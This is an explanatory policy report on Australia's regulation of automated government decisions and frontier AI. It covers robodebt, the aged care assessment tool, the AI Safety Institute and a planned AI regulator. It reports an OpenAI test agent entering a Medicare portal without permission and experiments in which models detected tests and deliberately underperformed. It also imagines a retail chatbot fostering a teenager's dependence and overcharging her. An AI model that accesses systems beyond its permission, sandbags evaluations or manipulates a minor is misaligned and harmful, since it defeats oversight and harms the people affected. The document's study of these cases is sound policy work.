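The yearly total is correct, but averaging makes it look as if Jess hid A$13,000 of income while she was on benefits. If each dollar of income reduced her benefit by 50 cents (a simplification), she would appear to owe A$6,500. Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earned the same amount every fortnight, and people who need benefits for part of the year usually have uneven incomes.

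Under the robodebt scheme, the government removed staff from existing checks. It hoped to raise as many debts in a week as the department usually raised in a year, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. The scheme ran from 2016 to 2019 and calculated debts for more than 400,000 people, many on low incomes. The independent MP Kate Chaney (2026), in *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, links it to financial hardship, mental distress and, in some cases, suicide.

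The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme early on and found several flaws in 2017, but did not call income averaging unlawful. The royal commission later heard that the department had withheld key documents about the scheme's possible illegality from the Ombudsman's office, as reported in The New Daily's *Department withheld key robodebt advice from Commonwealth Ombudsman* (2023).

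The government was also slow to stop the scheme. According to Sadler in *ServicesAus’ tech systems made robodebt worse*, it admitted that robodebt was "legally insufficient" and began refunds in 2020, but kept recovering some of the unlawful debts, partly because its computer systems were not good enough to stop the recoveries.

### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) delivered its report, with 57 recommendations, on 7 July 2023. It called robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023).

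Recommendation 17.1 asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. It also said that people should have a clear way to seek review, that departments' websites should explain in plain language how the process works, and that departments should let independent experts examine their algorithms and "business rules", the instructions a program follows. Such an examination could have exposed robodebt very early, because a welfare lawyer who read "divide annual income by 26" would have seen the problem in minutes.

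Recommendation 17.2 was that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The body would check whether systems were technically sound, fair, free of bias and easy to use.

The government accepted both recommendations. In September 2026, Chaney told Parliament that it had implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. She was right that no framework or audit body existed, but the commission had asked the government only to "consider" them, so it could do what it had agreed to without passing a law.

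### When a computer's decision counts as an official's

An official needs a power in an Act of Parliament to cancel somebody's payment. Since 2001, social security law has let the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make such decisions, which count as the head's own. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) found provisions authorising automated decisions in 46 Acts, on subjects from migration to veterans' entitlements. Parliament had added these provisions one at a time over more than two decades, so a person's protection depends on which Act the computer is applying.

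Some of the Acts authorise automation with few safeguards, but newer ones tend to include more. For example, a 2024 law on the sender names shown on text messages requires the regulator to announce on its website that it is using automated decisions.

The rules on reasons and correction also vary. Australians have no general common law right to reasons for a government decision, although legislation often gives them one if a tribunal or court could review the decision. Many Acts let an official replace a computer's wrong decision, but most don't require this even after the agency has found the error. The Acts also differ on the date a correction takes effect from, so someone whose payment wrongly stopped in March and resumed in June might get the missed payments under one Act but not under another.

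Another gap is that courts generally take "decision" to mean the final step that settles a matter. If a program recommends cancelling a payment and an officer clicks "approve" without reading the file, the officer has made the decision, and safeguards for automated decisions may not apply. The department recognised that some automated steps that contribute to a decision may need the same safeguards as a fully automated decision. Otherwise, an agency could avoid the rules by having a person approve each recommendation without checking it.

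General administrative law still applies to all of these systems. Whether a person or a computer makes a decision, it must be lawful, take account of relevant matters and ignore irrelevant ones. The Robodebt scheme broke that law for years. Courts and tribunals act only when somebody brings a case, and by then a program may have made the same mistake thousands of times.

### Fixed rules and systems that learn

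Most automated systems in federal agencies follow fixed rules. In the department's example, a program checks an applicant's identity documents and approves a payment if she is over 18. An expert can compare that rule with the Act, and the applicant can find out exactly why the program rejected her claim. Robodebt also followed fixed rules, and it caused harm without using AI.

Other systems learn from past data. Suppose an Act allows grants for a "charitable purpose". A program trained on earlier applications could predict whether a new one qualifies. Nobody wrote the rule it uses, so the agency has none to publish, and even the programmers may be unable to say why it rejected a particular charity. If officials used to be harsher on small migrant groups, the program may have learned to do the same.

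A tribunal could still reconsider the rejected application and approve it. But it would struggle to tell whether the same fault had affected other charities, because it would have no written rule to check them against. Chaney argues that AI tools may be unlawful if they cannot give a meaningful explanation. A tribunal can at least question an official about what she considered, although people can't fully explain their own judgements either.

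Fixed rules suit only decisions with one right answer. When an Act requires an official to weigh someone's circumstances, a program with preset criteria may treat every case alike and ignore the circumstances Parliament wanted considered.

### What agencies must already disclose

Federal agencies have had a compulsory policy on their use of AI since September 2024, and the latest version dates from December 2025. They must publish a transparency statement about their general approach to AI, keep an internal register of uses, and name an official accountable for each use. They must also assess the impact of AI tools before using them and have a way to report incidents.

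Chaney points out that the policy covers only AI, so it would not have applied to robodebt and doesn't apply to most of the automated systems that agencies use today. It is also not a law. She cites research suggesting that some agencies don't comply, and it is unclear whether the Digital Transformation Agency, which receives their reports, makes them comply.

Freedom of information law already requires most agencies to publish the operational information they use to make decisions about the public. In January 2026, the OAIC reported on the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and another nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. None had published a policy on how they used it. Some of the 23 may have had nothing to disclose, since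 an agency can have the authority without using it, but the websites did not make clear which ones.

A broader duty starts on 10 December 2026 and applies to agencies as well as companies. Their privacy policies must state the kinds of decisions they automate and the kinds of personal information their computer programs use to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty covers decisions that a program makes alone and those in which it plays a substantial part.

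The duty applies to any computer program, so it would have covered robodebt. But a department could have complied by writing in its privacy policy that it used tax records to calculate overpayments. Even if Jess had read the policy, she would have learned nothing about averaging. The government has also agreed to give people a right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made, but has left the details to the wider privacy reforms.

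### Payments cancelled after the law changed

Two later cases suggest that not every department learned from robodebt. The first involved a computer system that tracks whether job seekers look for work and attend appointments, which they must do to keep their benefits.

From April 2022, the law required a person to exercise judgement before cancelling a payment, but the system kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found these cancellations unlawful and described their likely effect on people as "profound, if not catastrophic". Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reported 964 such cancellations.

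IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the agencies' routine quality checks missed the problem for more than two years. The law changed after the program's launch, so testing it beforehand would not have helped. The agencies needed someone to compare the program with the law each time Parliament amended it. The Ombudsman also found that the head of the employment department had not yet set up the digital protections framework that legislation required. The department has since been reviewing the cases and paying compensation.

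### The aged care algorithm

The other case affects older people who need help at home. Since November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has determined how much government-funded care they can get. A human assessor visits the person and enters the answers to a set of questions. One algorithm then assigns a level of funding, and another determines how urgently the person needs it. The assessor cannot change either result.

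iTnews reports that some people who asked for a new assessment because their health had worsened were given a lower level of support. By July 2026, the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. According to Chaney, reviewers could only reassess the person and enter the answers into the same program, which then made the decision, and a review could take up to 90 days.

Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* explains that the tool combines 11 established measures of health and ability, and that their errors add up. In a hypothetical example, if each measure were right 95% of the time and the errors were unrelated, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people. Fewer than 43% of decisions would be wrong, because many of the errors would be too small to change somebody's funding.

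On 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with either of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. The report said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department explained more, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The investigation is strong evidence that people could not understand or correct a bad result, but it did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong.

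In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The department's better argument is that a standard tool can share out limited aged care money fairly and consistently. If assessors could change results freely, a frail man with a generous assessor might get more help than an equally frail woman with a strict one. That is a good reason to limit overrides, but not to ban them. The department could let assessors override a result if they recorded why, then check whether some assessors overrode results much more often than others.

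The Ombudsman recommended a law to let officials replace a decision that was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. A Senate committee asked for a similar power in an interim report in November, according to *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026). The Senate had already passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgement rather than replace it, but in July the bill was still waiting for a vote in the House.

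The government chose a narrower fix. It expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. An independent review of the algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, 11 months after the tool became compulsory. It was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce a person's result.

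### Speed, consistency and error at scale

The case for automation is still strong. Welfare and migration laws are complicated and change often, and the officials who apply them may be new, rushed or poorly trained. A program can apply the same rule to everyone within seconds. Few people would want an official to calculate their Medicare rebate by hand after each visit to the doctor.

If officials get 3% of a million decisions wrong and a program gets 1% wrong, the program makes 10,000 mistakes instead of 30,000. But the officials' mistakes vary, and a colleague may notice some of them. The program may make the same mistake about everybody in a similar position, such as every casual worker with an uneven income, so that group could have a high error rate even though the average is low.

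An agency that finds a fault in its software can correct it for everyone at once if it has kept good records, whereas retraining a thousand officials takes much longer. The safety of automation therefore depends heavily on how quickly the agency finds its mistakes. Robodebt ran for about three years and the unlawful cancellations for more than two, which is far too long when the people affected need the money for rent.

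### The options for a framework

The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. It set out possible safeguards for each stage of an automated system's life, without choosing between them.

| Stage | Possible safeguards | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Assess the risks to people's rights, privacy and data | Agencies already do other risk assessments, so some work would be duplicated |
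| While the system runs | Audit it, update it when the law changes, and publish statistics and business rules | Fraudsters could use detailed rules to design successful false claims |
| When it makes a decision | Tell the person, give reasons, refer hard cases to an official, and let officials replace wrong decisions | People may ignore notices if they get one for every routine decision |
| Afterwards | Allow review within the agency, by an outside tribunal, or both | New review rights could overlap with existing ones |

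One option would let a computer make decisions in a person's favour but refer possible refusals or penalties to an official. The department thought this would often add cost and delay for nothing, because an official with no discretion would have to reach the same result. That reasoning assumes the facts are right, and in robodebt they were wrong. An official could have asked Jess for her payslips and found that she owed nothing.

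Publishing the business rules would have done more to stop robodebt than telling people about the automation, because they also needed to know how the system had calculated the debt. For the job seekers, the most useful safeguard would have been a duty to update the system when the law changed. Older people assessed by the aged care tool mainly need an official who can replace a wrong result.

All the options allow exemptions, for example to protect national security or trade secrets. The exemption for trade secrets could leave a large gap if a private supplier built the system and refused to let experts examine it. Many of those consulted wanted exemptions only in exceptional cases.

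The paper gives much less detail on who would check that agencies followed the rules. The department said only that work on the framework would inform the government's thinking about an audit body. The Ombudsman could take on the role but would need more staff. The experience of 2017 suggests that an auditor needs access to an agency's legal advice as well as its code.

The Attorney-General's Department received 41 submissions and 20 responses to a short survey. Its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) reports that 90% of survey respondents said it was very important to be able to ask for a review. Half wanted stricter rules for computers than for people, and nobody wanted looser ones. Twenty volunteers cannot represent the public, but lawyers were also concerned. The Law Council of Australia's *Use of Automated Decision-making by Government* (2025) called a consistent framework "imperative".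 The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision-making by government* said the reform should start from the principle that agencies should not automate a decision if doing so would be unlawful, unfair or irrational.

### What has appeared since July

The Attorney-General's Department last updated its consultation page, *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), in August 2025, when it added a summary of the responses. The July statement came 11 months later but did not say which safeguards the government preferred.

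Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to assess the risks of automating significant decisions, tell the people affected and explain the result to them. Officials would need the power to override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). Unlike the government's AI policy, it would cover simple programs such as robodebt.

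The bill had no recorded progress after the day she introduced it, but ministers could still adopt parts of it. Patricia Sparrow, head of the older people's group COTA Australia, supported urgent safeguards. She said the government should not use automated systems for important decisions while "promising to work out the rules tomorrow".

The government has sought to automate more difficult decisions. Its 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, provides for computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and making judgements that ordinarily need a person. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that automated decisions under the scheme would be harder to review. Chaney's bill would generally forbid agencies to automate judgements of this kind. The government has not said whether its own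 framework would do the same.

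## How does Australia plan to regulate the most capable AI models?

In November 2026, after an OpenAI agent got into a government website, Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He also announced compulsory safety duties, but neither the regulator nor the duties exist in law yet. None of the five July priorities sets rules for developing frontier AI. The digital duty of care comes closest, but it covers services that people use, and a model can do damage before its developer releases it.

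### Everyday harms and frontier risks

Shortly before the July statement, Andrew Charlton divided AI safety into two areas, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). One was immediate, everyday harm from wider use of AI. The other was frontier risk, where advanced models could create entirely new kinds of harm.

The five priorities belong almost entirely to the first area, where existing regulators can usually act. Frontier risks come from the model itself, which may end up in thousands of products, and no Australian regulator is responsible for models. The two areas overlap, though. For example, an AI agent breaking into a hospital's computers would be a frontier safety problem for its developer, and it would also harm patients whose operations were cancelled.

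Chaney, the independent MP, said the government had taken "a hands-off approach" and was moving too slowly. Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI institute, thought existing laws would not be enough. He cared less about whether new protections came in one AI act or several laws.

For frontier risks, the ministers pointed in July to the AI Safety Institute.

### What the AI Safety Institute does

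The government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*. The institute is part of the industry department, and its head is Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist.

*Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) lists three tasks that Charlton gave the institute: testing and analysing new models, helping regulators and agencies respond to AI risks, and shaping the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests. Conroy plans to work on both immediate harms and frontier risks, paying particular attention to the people most exposed to them.

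By July, the institute had begun safety tests on frontier systems, according to the Australian Government. The ministers did not say which models it had tested or what it had found. It also had three sets of partners:

- **CSIRO**, the national science agency, works with it on research that includes alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with people's goals and values.
- **The Gradient Institute**, a research organisation, had finished a project with it on multi-agent risk, which arises when AI agents deal with each other without supervision. Shops' pricing agents that learn to keep prices high together would be an example.
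- **The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science** brings it together with its foreign counterparts to work on good safety practice.

Testing has limits even when the testers are good. Weatherall points to experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed badly. A model that fails to write working attack code in a test may therefore still be able to write it.

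Access is another problem. The institute is not a regulator, so it relies on companies' cooperation for anything that an ordinary customer can't see. Customers see the finished product with its filters on, so testers need the developer's help to find out what the model could do without them, or what the next model will be able to do.

The institute also has less funding than its counterparts in Singapore, Canada and Britain. In its April response to the Senate, the government put the institute's budget at A$29.8 million over four years, while Weatherall puts it at A$29.4 million. Either figure is a little over A$7 million a year. By Weatherall's figures, Singapore's institute gets around A$11 million a year and Canada's about A$10 million. Britain allocated its institute around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review, roughly 16 times Australia's four-year total.

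Canada's and Singapore's institutes do similar work to Australia's, so their budgets are a more useful comparison than the US$19 billion that Weatherall notes OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. Testing a model costs far less than building one. If each employee cost A$250,000 a year, including overheads, Australia's budget would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing.

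### The Medicare incident

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent in internal testing entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. The government learned of it only in September. Albanese said the agent was not believed to have accessed any personal information.

The agent was an experimental model without all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. The institute could have tested every model on sale in Australia without coming across it.

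### The announcement of 10 November

On 10 November, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator and new duties for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six. A company would have to:

1. keep security controls in place at every stage of development and deployment
2. identify and reduce major risks from its models
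3. tell the government about cybersecurity incidents
4. allow independent assessment of its models
5. publish and maintain a safety and security framework, covering how it governs and manages risk
6. adapt as the rules change with the technology.

The first duty matters because it covers AI that is still in development, as the Medicare agent was. The fifth requires a company to publish its safety promises, so the regulator and the public can compare them with what it does. The government had dropped its mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI a year earlier, and these duties bring back something similar for a much smaller group of companies. A bank that built its own loan-scoring system, for example, would probably not count as a frontier AI company.

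The AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and the regulator would enforce the duties. Engineers may talk more openly to testers who cannot fine them, but this split only works if the testers pass their findings on to the regulator. The institute would be independent of the companies but not of the government, and the department it belongs to is also responsible for attracting AI investment.

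Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled people were in the plan and how anyone would know that they were capable. The government had apparently not settled who would do the work, since the rapid review it published the same day asked the institute to consider what capacity it needs.

### What the rapid review recommended

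The government had ordered the review in September. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked whether existing laws, responsibilities and ways of sharing information were good enough for a cyber incident involving AI. PM&C led the work with several other bodies, some of which were assessing their own response. They included the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber security and intelligence agency), the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, which runs Medicare's systems.

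The government accepted all 18 recommendations. Many are only for officials to "consider" something, as were the robodebt royal commission's recommendations on automation, so accepting them does not commit the government to a new law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation on incident reports sets no rule or starting date.

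| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI safety regulator | Promised, but needs an Act |
| The six duties on frontier companies | Promised, but not yet drafted in public |
| Penalties for breaching them | Promised as "significant", with no amount |
| Deadline for reporting an incident, and what counts as one | Under consideration |
| Criminal penalties for the worst breaches | Under consideration |
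| "Failure to prevent" offence | Under consideration |

Some early reports overstated the plan's progress. So, for example, wrote that the government "has established" the regulator, but nine days later EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) still described it as planned. There was also no sign of a definition of a frontier AI company, which will determine who has to comply.

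Other recommendations concern the government's own computers and include stronger basic defences, AI training for staff, and fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Agencies responsible for national crisis plans are to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards in those plans. These measures don't depend on a foreign company's cooperation, and they would also help against human hackers.

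The government published the report's recommendations but not the full text, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Defence minister Richard Marles said the report showed that the agencies overseeing cyber security were among the best in the world, but nobody outside the government can check this without the full text.

### How fast is a rapid report?

White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that cyber security minister Tony Burke, announcing the measures, said companies would have to report "immediately" when AI goes rogue. The Medicare incident shows why the wording of such a rule matters, because the delay had three parts.

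After a review of billions of agent runs, OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. It waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not hear of it for nine more days, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

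The draft privacy bill gives companies 72 hours to report a data breach after they become aware of it. If the same limit had applied to this incident, the government would have known by the middle of August, which is much better than September but still eight weeks after the event. To shorten the time before OpenAI noticed, the law would have to make companies monitor their agents more closely. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't.

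The government itself caused the third delay. A requirement to report quickly is of little use if the report sits in a general inbox, so the regulator will need a staffed contact point.

The reporting rule also needs a threshold. The review refers to "misaligned" behaviour, which roughly means a model doing something its developer did not intend. A coding agent that deletes the wrong file would qualify, and a large company may see such mistakes every hour. If it had to report them all, the serious ones would be hard to find. A narrower rule could cover only cases where an agent enters someone else's system, evades its developer's controls or causes real damage.

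### The "failure to prevent" offence

The review also suggested that the government consider creating a new crime. A company would commit the crime if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

The idea addresses a gap in hacking law, where offences generally depend on what a person meant to do. If staff ask an AI agent to research health spending and it breaks into a server to get the figures, nobody may have intended a break-in, and software cannot be guilty of a crime. Information Age reports that Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. Burke said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

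Under the proposed offence, the court would consider what the company did beforehand, including whether it limited the agent's access to the internet and whether anyone watched what the agent was doing. It would also consider whether earlier versions had tried to get around blocks. A prosecutor would not have to find a guilty employee. Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent their associates from bribing foreign officials.

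"Reasonable steps" is harder to define for AI than for bribery, where companies have had decades to develop training and audits. Methods for controlling AI agents are newer and less reliable, so experts could disagree about what a careful developer would have done. The threat of prosecution might also discourage companies from searching old records for incidents, which OpenAI did. The government could reduce that risk by counting a prompt and full report in the company's favour.

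### The national AI standards

The regulator and the six duties are to be part of the national AI standards. When the Prime Minister promised those standards in July, they were mainly for data centres and creative work, and the government did not yet know about the Medicare incident. Baker McKenzie expects that operators of large data centres will have to pay for new power supplies and any extra water infrastructure they need, and put more electricity into the grid than they take out.

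National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets with state and territory leaders, discussed the plan in August and agreed that governments need to manage the effects of large data centres on energy, water and land. The federal government is to work with the states on consistent standards. It intends to legislate in early 2027, and its law is to complement state planning approvals, not duplicate them.

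The leaders' statement does not mention the safety of frontier models. It refers to "conditions associated with delivering AI training", which could mean training models or, since the statement also promises help with skills, training people.

State support matters a great deal for data centres, because the states control most planning decisions, but it matters less for frontier safety. The federal Parliament could probably pass the safety duties without the states' agreement, because the Constitution lets it make laws about foreign corporations, which include most frontier developers.

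Farmers worried about water, musicians worried about copyright and technology companies worried about both will all want changes to the combined package. If they hold up the legislation, the safety duties may be delayed too, unless the government puts those duties in a separate bill.

### What the joint select committee recommended

Parliament's joint committee on AI had until 30 November to report. Its final report, with more than 40 recommendations, was out by 24 November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

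The committee had already sent Albanese early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. An expert inside a company could notice problems during development, when an outside tester might not know the model exists. But such experts may grow close to their colleagues, and the company would have to trust them with its secrets.

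The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted that letter, and one senator was worried about interference. The committee was bipartisan, and its opposition co-chair, Jonno Duniam, publicly supported its advice on copyright the next day.

The final report backs an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had announced two weeks earlier. It also proposes:

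- a permanent parliamentary committee to watch developments in AI
- payment for Australian creators when companies train models on their work, with penalties for companies that don't comply
- earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI.

The committee supports training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies that do it, and wants some computing capacity reserved for domestic use. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* summarises these proposals. There was no sign of a government response by 5 December.

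### Can Australia enforce rules on foreign developers?

Few companies develop frontier models in Australia. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, welcomed the standards, according to So. But she said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and she wants companies to train models on Australian computers. A government can inspect a data centre in Sydney, and a company that has spent billions of dollars on one can't easily leave.

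Arabia is right that this would help, but "only" is too strong. Australia already enforces laws against foreign technology companies because they do business there. For example, it fined the hotel website Trivago, and the digital duty of care allows fines based on global revenue. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) says the planned duties would apply to frontier companies "operating in Australia". OpenAI has Australian customers, so the law could cover it even though the Medicare agent was never for sale, if Parliament words the duties to include models being developed overseas.

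OpenAI has said it will work with the government on the legislation, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reports. That is encouraging, but OpenAI has just apologised for an incident and has little choice. Its response to a requirement that delayed a profitable model would be a better test of its support for regulation.

Britain's experience suggests that having developers nearby is not enough. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and the British institute is far better funded than Australia's. Yet *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists what British regulation lacks, including legal powers to get access to models, mandatory incident reports and a power to stop dangerous development or use. Australia's plan would cover access and incident reports, but the measures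 announced in November do not include a power to stop a model.

Australia would still be unable to enforce its rules against some developers. A foreign company with no Australian customers or property could ignore a fine. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate, because anyone can download and run them and the developer no longer controls them after release. The British committee treats their release as irreversible and wants stronger safeguards beforehand, but only a country with power over the developer can require them.

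A company could also keep its newest models out of Australia if complying with the rules would cost more than the market is worth. That is less likely if other countries have similar rules, since the company could then use one set of tests and reports for all of them. The review's terms of reference mention a global approach to common standards for reporting incidents, which would suit a small market like Australia.

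The duty to report may be the hardest rule to enforce from a distance. The government found out about the Medicare incident because OpenAI told it. A company that kept quiet might never be caught, especially if the agent left no obvious damage. Larger fines help only if the government has some chance of discovering an incident, which it could do through inspectors, better monitoring of its systems, or employees who can speak up safely. The British committee lists whistleblower protection as another gap.

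Attracting developers, as Arabia suggests, would also conflict with the government's own plans. She named copyright licensing as the first barrier to training models in Australia. Albanese has ruled out a copyright exception for companies that mine text and data, and the parliamentary committee wants those companies to pay creators. But the review recommends that the government encourage frontier companies to set up research and training in the country. A regulator would have more power over a developer with a large Australian data centre, but ministers who had worked hard to attract that investment might be slower to let the regulator use that power.

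## Do the priorities work together as one plan?

The five priorities do not yet form one plan. Four ministers lead them, under different laws and on different timetables, and nobody has clear responsibility for coordinating them. The regulators share information, but each enforces its own law. A single AI regulator would simplify some of this, but it could not fill the gaps Parliament has left in the law.

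### Old promises

Henry Fraser, a law researcher at the Queensland University of Technology, set out the main criticisms two days after the July statement. Fraser argued that the priorities were mostly old policies the government had neglected for months or years, that they fitted awkwardly under the name "AI safety", and that nobody was in charge of coordinating them.

The dates mostly support him on the first point.

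| Priority | Earlier promise or proposal | Time before the July statement | First public result after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Promised in November 2024 | 20 months | Draft bill after seven weeks |
| Privacy | Second round promised in 2024 | More than 18 months | Draft bill after six weeks |
| AI safety at work | Forum first met in April 2026 | Under three months | None from the forum |
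| Consumer protection | Treasury consulted on AI in late 2024 | More than 18 months | None |
| Automated decisions | Royal commission recommendation in July 2023 | Three years | None |

The ministers were open about this, saying the list would build on "ongoing efforts". Fraser's claim of neglect applies less well to the duty of care than to the other priorities. The government consulted on the duty over the summer of 2025–26 and published its design in May, so work was well under way by July. The claim fits automated decisions best, since the government had published nothing new on them for 11 months.

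The government also seems to have been slow on AI generally. It took 16 months to answer the Senate's AI committee. According to Fraser, it spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up an advisory body of AI experts, then scrapped it in February 2026 with little explanation.

It is hard to tell whether the July statement sped anything up. The drafts of the duty of care and the privacy bill together run to well over 100 pages, so officials had almost certainly started writing them before July. Being on the list may still have helped those bills get time in Parliament. Fraser doubted that the government could deliver the duty of care, but it did so in four months.

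He also found it odd to call consumer risks a priority when the Treasury had concluded in October 2025 that consumer law was basically fit for AI. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests. The Treasury mainly asked whether existing rights apply to AI products, and they do. Surveillance pricing raises a different question, which is whether Parliament should restrict a practice that is mostly legal.

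### The "AI safety" label

Fraser's second criticism is about the name. Most of the laws involved are not specifically about AI. The duty of care covers ordinary social media feeds, the Privacy Act covers a dentist's contact list, and a framework for automated decisions would need to cover simple programs like robodebt. That breadth is useful, because a person whose payment is wrongly stopped has the same problem whether or not the program used AI.

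The label could still lead people to the wrong regulator. In November, the government also used "AI safety" in the name of its planned regulator for frontier AI companies. A father whose daughter had become dependent on a companion chatbot might reasonably complain to that regulator instead of the eSafety Commissioner, the one he would need.

### What the Office of AI does

Albanese had created the Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet five days before the July statement, but Fraser thought its role, resources and powers were unclear. The department's *Office of AI* describes the office's job as designing the national AI standards and getting them through Parliament. The office is also meant to "unlock AI training in Australia".

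The office will "bring together the work ministers are undertaking across government" so that investment in AI benefits Australians. That could include the five priorities, but the description does not mention them. No staff number appears to have been published by 5 December, so it is hard to judge how much the office could coordinate beyond the standards. According to Computer Weekly's *Australia launches Office of AI to drive world-first national framework*, Albanese wanted Australia to be the first country to govern AI through a single national framework, but five separate consumer projects do not look much like a single framework.

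Tarre (2026) reported in *Industry welcomes Australia's new National Office of AI* that industry figures broadly welcomed the office but warned that new structures and laws would not be enough.

The AI Safety Institute, which belongs to a different department, is also supposed to coordinate action across government. Fraser wanted a clearer relationship between the two bodies, and a better-funded, more independent institute with powers to hold companies to account. Industry minister Tim Ayres has defended the small budget, telling a Senate hearing that the institute could do similar work to its foreign peers, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*.

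The Prime Minister's staff should not direct the regulators, who need to be able to investigate a company that ministers like. But somebody could compare bills before they reach Parliament to check that their definitions, age limits and starting dates make sense together. Neither the office nor the institute clearly has that job.

### A shopping chatbot and a 15-year-old

Suppose a large clothing retailer gives its app a chatbot called Pip. Zoe, who is 15, asks it about jackets and then keeps talking. Pip remembers the names of the girls at her school and tells her that it understands her better than they do. She mentions that she has stopped eating lunch.

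The retailer stores all this. Its software works out that Zoe badly wants a jacket before a party on Saturday. Other customers can buy it for A$100, but Pip offers it to her for A$120 and calls this "your special price". (The retailer, the chatbot and Zoe are imaginary.)

| What the retailer does | Who would act | Main rule | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets Pip replace Zoe's friends | eSafety Commissioner | Digital duty of care | From about December 2027 |
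| Stores her messages and uses them to set a price | OAIC | Privacy Act | Now, with stricter rules in draft |
| Calls a higher price "special" | ACCC | Ban on misleading conduct | Now |
| Uses her trust in Pip to press her to buy | ACCC | Ban on unfair trading practices | From July 2027 |
| Charges her more and says nothing about it | Perhaps nobody | None written for this | Undecided |

The friendship is a matter for the eSafety Commissioner. Pip imitates closeness and disparages Zoe's friends, so it probably meets both conditions of the amendment on emotional dependence. The retailer would struggle to argue that stopping this was impracticable, because a chatbot can sell jackets without claiming to be the customer's best friend. If Pip praised Zoe for skipping lunch, it could also breach the rule on material that encourages eating disorders.

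The OAIC deals with the messages. What Zoe says about lunch may be health information, which a company normally needs consent to collect. Under the OAIC's current guidance, a company that cannot assess each young person individually may generally presume that a 15-year-old can consent. Zoe therefore counts as a child under the duty of care and is too young for a social media account, but she is possibly old enough to agree to the use of her health information. Each age limit may have good reasons behind it, but nobody seems to have considered them together.

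The ACCC could act on the words "your special price", since most people would take them to mean a discount.

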